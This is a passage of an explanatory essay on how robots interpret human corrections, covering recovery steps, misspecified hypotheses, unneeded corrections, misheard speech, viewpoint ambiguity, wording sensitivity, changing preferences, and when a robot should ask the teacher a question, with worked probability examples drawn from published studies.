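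The robot also shouldn't treat a step as unwanted just because the narration left it out. Suppose the robot again starts at even odds, and a teacher omits 51 per cent of the steps she wants, as the surgeons did, and 95 per cent of the steps she doesn't want. Leaving a step out then lowers the probability that she wants it only from 0.50 to 0.35. If the robot set the probability to zero, no later correction could raise it under Bayes' rule.

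The robot also needs access to the earlier narration when it interprets a correction. To save time, Kim and colleagues omitted the original recordings when they asked the model to revise a program after a player had watched it run. In two cases, the player's feedback relied on something they had explained earlier, and the model deleted parts of the program that the player wanted. One player had finished by saying "Okay, we can stop here", which the model took literally, cutting the program short.

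## When do corrections mislead about intent?

The model took the soccer player's exact words, "Okay, we can stop here," literally and got the intent wrong. Robots that learn from corrections can make similar errors even when the teacher is honest and attentive, and the best remedy depends on the cause of the error.

### Steps that only a mistake made necessary

Suppose the robot models the task by listing every step the teacher asks for. If the bag sags shut and she says "use the sponge to open the bag wider", the robot would add "widen the bag with the sponge" to the list. If it was about to pack the tape holder, it might also conclude that it has to pick up the sponge first. But the teacher doesn't want widening the bag to be a step in the task, and she doesn't mind which item goes in first.

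The extra step could also do damage. If the bag is already open, pushing a sponge into it might knock out the pen. Kwon and colleagues' replayed push similarly spoiled eight runs that would have succeeded without it.

One remedy is to tag corrections as the teacher gives them. The foot pedals in Shi and colleagues' experiments did this, but they recorded only whether the operator was responding to a mistake. "Open the bag first" would also be tagged as a correction, although the teacher wants that step every time. A more useful tag would record whether the teacher would want the step if nothing had gone wrong.

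A robot could also compare runs. If the teacher accepts a run in which the bag never sagged and the robot never widened it, widening is probably not part of the task. Suppose the robot starts at even odds that the step is required, and the teacher would notice a missing step half the time. If she says nothing, the probability that the step is required falls from 0.50 to 0.33 after one such run and to 0.11 after three. However, a robot that already widens the bag on every run would have to skip the step now and then to make this comparison, at times when a mistake would do little harm.

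Discarding the correction altogether would lose the subgoal behind it. The teacher wanted the bag wider because its mouth was too narrow for the next item, and she would probably endorse "the mouth is wide enough" as a subgoal. The sponge was only a means of reaching it. A robot that stored "if the mouth is too narrow for the next item, widen it" would keep the subgoal and skip the recovery when the mouth is already wide enough.

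### Corrections that fit nothing the robot knows

A robot can interpret a correction only through the explanations it has. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) studied this problem in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, with people who pushed a robot arm as it carried a cup. Suppose a person wants the cup upright, but the robot considers only the cup's distance from the table. A push that straightens the cup will probably also raise or lower it a little. An ordinary learner would treat the change in height as the purpose of the push and adjust how high it carries the cup.

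Bobu and colleagues' robot first checks whether the push makes sense as an attempt to change something it knows about. Jeon, Milli and Dragan's formula used a number β for how reliably a person picks the best option. Here, the robot estimates β from each push:

β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

Here u is the person's actual push, and u\* is the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. k is the number of dimensions in a push, and λ is the weight the model gives to the person's effort. If someone pushes straight down to lower the cup, u and u\* are almost the same and β is large. If she twists the gripper and accidentally lowers the cup, she has used much more effort than lowering it required, so β is small.

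Suppose k / 2λ is 10 and the squared size of the push is 25. Then β is 10 if the gentlest push has a squared size of 24, but only 0.5 if that squared size is 5.

The robot uses β to estimate w, the probability that a feature it knows about explains the push. It then scales what it learns:

new weights = old weights − α × w × change in features

The weights measure how strongly the robot avoids each feature, and α sets how fast it learns. The robot learns fully from the push when w is close to 1 and keeps its old weights when w is close to 0.

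In the main study, 12 people corrected the arm on four tasks. In two, it carried the cup too high, and in the other two, it held the cup at the wrong angle. The robot had the relevant feature in one task of each pair. When it lacked the feature, the cautious robot ended up significantly closer to the desired behaviour than one that trusted every push. When it had the feature, the two didn't differ significantly, so there was no sign that caution slowed the robot down.

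Participants also noticed less unwanted learning with the cautious robot, but they didn't rate it significantly higher for doing the task their way or for understanding how they wanted it done. Learning less from a puzzling correction keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing, but it doesn't teach the robot what the person wanted.

The method can also fail by coincidence. In a test with full demonstrations, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide the arm so that the cup stayed away from their bodies, although the robot had no feature for that distance. Some of their paths also happened to avoid a laptop, and from one of these the robot confidently inferred that the person cared about the laptop. The researchers expect this problem to grow as robots consider more explanations, because one of them will usually fit. A language model that can generate a reason for almost any remark would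 be especially prone to it. More varied corrections would help, since a wrong explanation is unlikely to fit them all.

Speech has an advantage here because it can name the missing feature, as in "keep the cup upright", but the robot still needs a way to represent that feature. Kwon and colleagues describe this problem in their own system, where no amount of feedback could convey "the other bowl".

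A robot that interprets speech could also reserve some probability for "none of these explanations". Suppose it reserves 10 per cent, and the teacher then says something that would be 10 per cent likely if the right explanation is missing from the robot's list, but only 2 per cent likely if it is on the list. The probability that the right explanation is missing rises to 0.010 / (0.010 + 0.018), or about 36 per cent, which would be a good reason for the robot to ask the teacher what she meant.

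### Corrections the robot did not need

Teachers sometimes miss a mistake or point it out late, but they can also correct a robot that was about to succeed. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 60 people much the same shape-sorting task as in the study of correction timing, with 64 attempts each. Half of the people worked with a competent robot, programmed to succeed in 75 per cent of attempts without help, and the other half with one programmed to succeed in only 25 per cent.

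The researchers expected people to trust the competent robot and let more of its mistakes pass. They report the opposite:

| What people did | Competent robot | Incompetent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected an attempt that would have succeeded | 9.8% | 2.0% |
| Let a failing attempt continue | 2.8% | 11.3% |

When the robot's movements were efficient or made its goal obvious, people also corrected the competent robot about a second earlier than the less competent one. Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a good robot to a higher standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt. This would fit MacGlashan and colleagues' finding that people scolded a virtual dog for a step they had praised earlier, when the dog was doing worse.

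The paper's figures are inconsistent. The competent robot would fail in 16 of its 64 attempts, so if people missed 2.8 per cent of these failures, only about 1 per cent of the attempts they didn't correct should have been failures. The paper reports 7.1 per cent. For the incompetent robot, the same calculation gives 26 per cent, but the paper reports 4.1 per cent. If the labels of the two robots were the wrong way round, the calculation would give 8.5 and 3.7 per cent, which are close to the published figures.

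If there was a mix-up, people were more lenient with the competent robot, as the researchers had predicted. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* repeats the published conclusion, but the discrepancy leaves the direction of the effect in doubt. The study still supports the view that people's readiness to correct a robot depends on how well it has been doing, as well as on what it is doing now.

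Wang and colleagues consider unneeded corrections less harmful than missed ones, because the person still guides the shape to the right hole. An unneeded verbal correction could do more harm. Suppose the robot reaches past the pen to open the bag, and the teacher thinks it is going for the pen and says "no, open the bag first". She has described her task accurately, but a robot that assumes every correction contradicts its last action would conclude that it was wrong to reach for the bag and look for a rule it had broken.

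The robot can avoid misreading a correction by comparing it with the step it was already carrying out. If they match, the correction confirms the subgoal and isn't evidence against the movement.

Making the robot's goal clearer might prevent some of these corrections. Wang and colleagues tried exaggerated movements that revealed the goal early, but found no significant effect on how accurately people judged whether the robot needed help. With only ten people in each condition, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Having the robot say "I'm opening the bag" might work better, since that names the subgoal directly.

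### Words the robot mishears

A robot has to recognise a spoken correction before it can interpret it, and older research on telephone systems found that corrections were harder to recognise than other speech. Hirschberg, Swerts and Litman, in *Labeling Corrections and Aware Sites in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, analysed 152 conversations between 39 students and TOOT, a system that gave train times. Of the students' 2,328 turns, 29 per cent were corrections of the system's errors. TOOT made transcription errors in 61 per cent of corrections and 33 per cent of other turns. It got details such as the city or time wrong in 53 per cent of corrections and 21 per cent of other turns.

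People tend to speak more slowly, loudly and carefully when a machine has misunderstood them. *Modeling hyperarticulate speech during human-computer error resolution* (Oviatt, Levow and colleagues, 1996) links such speech to more recognition errors. *Characterizing and Predicting Corrections in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Litman, Hirschberg and Swerts) reports exaggerated articulation in 52 per cent of corrections and 12 per cent of other turns in conversations with the TOOT dialogue system. TOOT misrecognised 70 per cent of the exaggerated corrections and 52 per cent of the other corrections.

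Exaggeration is only part of the reason TOOT misrecognised corrections, since 41 per cent of those it misrecognised sounded normal. *Corrections in spoken dialogue systems* (Swerts, Litman and Hirschberg, 2000) also found that TOOT misrecognised corrections more often than other speech whether or not people exaggerated them. Another likely reason is that the students were often repeating words TOOT had just failed to recognise, which wouldn't apply to someone correcting a robot's movement.

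Speech recognition has also improved a great deal since then. In 2006, Litman and colleagues were already citing evidence that exaggerated speech was becoming less of a problem. The TOOT figures are therefore a poor guide to how often a modern robot would mishear its teacher, but they do show which corrections are most at risk:

| Type of correction | Share with a transcription error |
|---|---|
| Repeats the original words | 45% |
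| Leaves something out | 52% |
| Rewords the request | 72% |
| Adds information | 90% |

Corrections that added information were longer, so TOOT had more chances to get a word wrong. A robot would have the same problem with a teacher who adds a reason or a condition, such as "go higher, because it's full", even though those words help it most in working out what she wants.

Mishearing one word can change what the robot learns. If it hears "no, open the bag first" as "now open the bag first", it will still open the bag, but it will miss the evidence that reaching for the pen was a mistake. Listening for the word "no" isn't a reliable way to detect corrections. In the TOOT conversations, only 23 per cent of the turns in which people first showed that they had noticed an error were a plain "no", and 43 per cent of plain "no"s had another purpose, such as answering a question.

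A robot could keep several possible transcripts and choose the one that best fits the scene. It can usually act on its best guess immediately if the action is easy to undo, but it should be more certain before it stores a rule.

### Whose left?

A robot can recognise the teacher's words correctly and still misinterpret the direction she means. If she sits across the table from the robot, her left is its right. If the gripper is 3 centimetres from a handle and moves 3 centimetres the wrong way, it ends up 6 centimetres away. She will then correct it again, and a robot that counts repeated corrections as stronger evidence would become more certain of the wrong direction.

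People and robots don't share a default viewpoint. Zha and colleagues found that people usually give directions relative to the object, while the VLAs that Kwon and colleagues tested often interpreted positions relative to the camera image. In one task, "the back bowl" meant the bowl nearest the robot, but the policy took the one on the left. Those were instructions rather than corrections, but "no, the back one" would presumably cause the same confusion.

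The reason for a correction often shows whose left the teacher means. Suppose the robot knows that it should grasp the handle, which is to its right, and the teacher says "left". She might say this 90 per cent of the time if she is using her own viewpoint, but perhaps 5 per cent of the time if she is using the robot's, because moving that way would take the gripper further from the handle. If the two viewpoints were equally likely at first, the probability that she means her own left rises to 95 per cent. The robot can then remember which viewpoint she uses. This doesn't work if the robot has the wrong target, in which case a landmark such as "towards the window" is safer than "left".

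### The same request in different words

A robot may also understand one wording of a correction and fail on another. *Rephrase Before You Act* (Watts and Cui, 2026) tested how much the wording of an instruction affects vision-language-action models in simulation. One model turned on a stove every time when told to "switch on the stove", but only 2 per cent of the time when told to "switch on the hot plate". Replacing "plate" with "dish" lowered success by 19 percentage points for one model and 56 for another. Even changing "Pepsi" to "pepsi" raised success by 44 points.

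Watts and Cui searched for pairs of phrases that gave different results and didn't adjust for the number of pairs they tested. Some of the smaller differences may therefore be due to chance, but a gap of 98 points over 50 trials per phrase is not.

A robot's sensitivity to wording can mislead it if it judges corrections by their results. Suppose a teacher says "put it on the dish", the robot fails, and she tries "put it on the plate", which works. A robot that keeps only successful corrections might conclude that she changed her mind about where the object should go, when she wanted the same thing both times.

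Watts and Cui's remedy is to reword each instruction before the robot acts on it. They measured how well a vision-language-action model followed many different phrasings and had a language model turn the results into 10 to 20 rules, such as never replacing "plate" with "dish". Another model then rewrites each new instruction according to these rules. On 12 tasks not used to write the rules, the success rate was 16 to 27 per cent higher than with the original wording.

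They applied the rules once, before the robot started, and didn't test corrections given partway through a task. Rewriting could also remove part of a correction's meaning. Shortening "open the bag first" to "open the bag" might help the robot carry out the step but lose the order. The robot should therefore keep the teacher's original words for learning and use the rewritten ones only for acting.

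### Wishes that change and teachers who disagree

Some corrections express a wish that the teacher didn't have when the robot started. For example, she may decide that she wants more M&M's only after she sees the trail mix in the bag. This preference is real, but it isn't evidence of what she wanted earlier, and it doesn't mean she overlooked a mistake when she accepted the previous bag.

Bobu and colleagues leave the problem of people changing their minds to future work. One simple approach is for the robot to become slightly less certain between sessions. Suppose it is 95 per cent sure that the teacher wants the tape holder packed before the sponge. If there is a 10 per cent chance that she has changed her mind, in which case either order is equally likely, the robot's certainty falls to 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 90 per cent.

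The difference is small until she corrects the robot. Suppose she says "no, sponge first", which is eight times as likely if she now prefers the sponge first. A robot that had stayed at 95 per cent would still be 70 per cent sure that the tape holder goes first. One that had allowed for a change of mind would be at 54 per cent, and a second such correction would easily make it switch. But allowing for changes also makes the robot less certain of preferences that haven't changed, so she may have to repeat some of them.

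Two teachers correcting a robot at the same time can cause a similar problem. If one always says "tape first" and the other always says "sponge first", a robot that treats them as one person would estimate a β near zero, as if that person chose at random. It would learn almost nothing, even though each teacher is consistent. Averaging their preferences can be worse. If one wants a cup carried 10 centimetres above the table and the other wants 30, a robot that settles on 20 satisfies neither.

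Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a robot that lacks the right goal from one that has the wrong model of the person. When two teachers share a robot, the model is wrong because it treats them as one person. Storing each preference with the teacher's name would solve this, and would also keep pruning like MEMO's from removing the less common preference. The teachers would still have to decide whose preference applies when they use the robot together.

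### When it is worth asking

A question can help with nearly all of these problems, but it interrupts the teacher. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that "open the bag first" describes a regular step and a 40 per cent chance that it describes a recovery. Suppose also that a wrong guess leads to five more corrections, and that answering a question takes the teacher as much effort as one correction. If the robot goes with its better guess, the teacher can expect to make 0.4 × 5 = 2 more corrections. Answering a question takes less effort than that, so the robot should ask.

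That assumes the robot understands the answer. If it misunderstands one answer in five, asking is equivalent to 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 2 corrections on average, which is no better than guessing. If the robot were 90 per cent sure, guessing would lead to only half a correction on average, so it should guess rather than ask her.

The TOOT conversations offer some evidence that checking is worth the effort. One version of the system asked for one detail at a time and confirmed each answer with questions like "Do you want to go to Chicago?" Another let people lead the conversation and confirmed nothing. A third mixed the two approaches, repeating what it had understood as it moved on.

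| Average per task | Confirms each answer | Repeats as it moves on | Confirms nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections | 1.3 | 4.6 | 7.1 |
| Misrecognised corrections | 0.3 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| Turns | 13.4 | 11.7 | 16.2 |

Confirming each answer took slightly longer than repeating it in passing, but people were more willing to use the version that confirmed each answer again. They gave it 3.5 out of 5, compared with 2.6 for the version that repeated what it had understood and 1.7 for the one that confirmed nothing. The versions also differed in who led the conversation, so confirmation may not explain all of the difference. A teacher watching a robot has more to attend to than someone on the phone, and might find the same questions more annoying.

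A robot that mishears part of a correction can ask about that part, so the teacher doesn't have to repeat everything. *Ask, Don't Guess* (2026) describes a speech recogniser that does this with questions such as "What did you say before 'so we'?" In two of the published examples, the recogniser also misheard the reply. A robot could reduce this risk by asking questions with only a few possible answers, or by pointing at the object it means.

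The wording of a question also affects the answer. When TOOT asked people to repeat themselves, 59 per cent of their corrections were exact repeats, compared with 32 per cent when it had misunderstood them. Similarly, "Should the bag always be open first?" might lead a teacher to state a general rule she had never considered. The robot could instead ask, "If the bag stays open next time, should I still widen it with the sponge?" The teacher can picture that case, and her answer would show whether widening the bag was only a recovery.

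The robot can widen the bag as she requested and wait until it has finished packing to ask its question, since the answer affects only what it does next time. By then she may have forgotten what happened, so it could show her a picture of the sagging bag when it asks.
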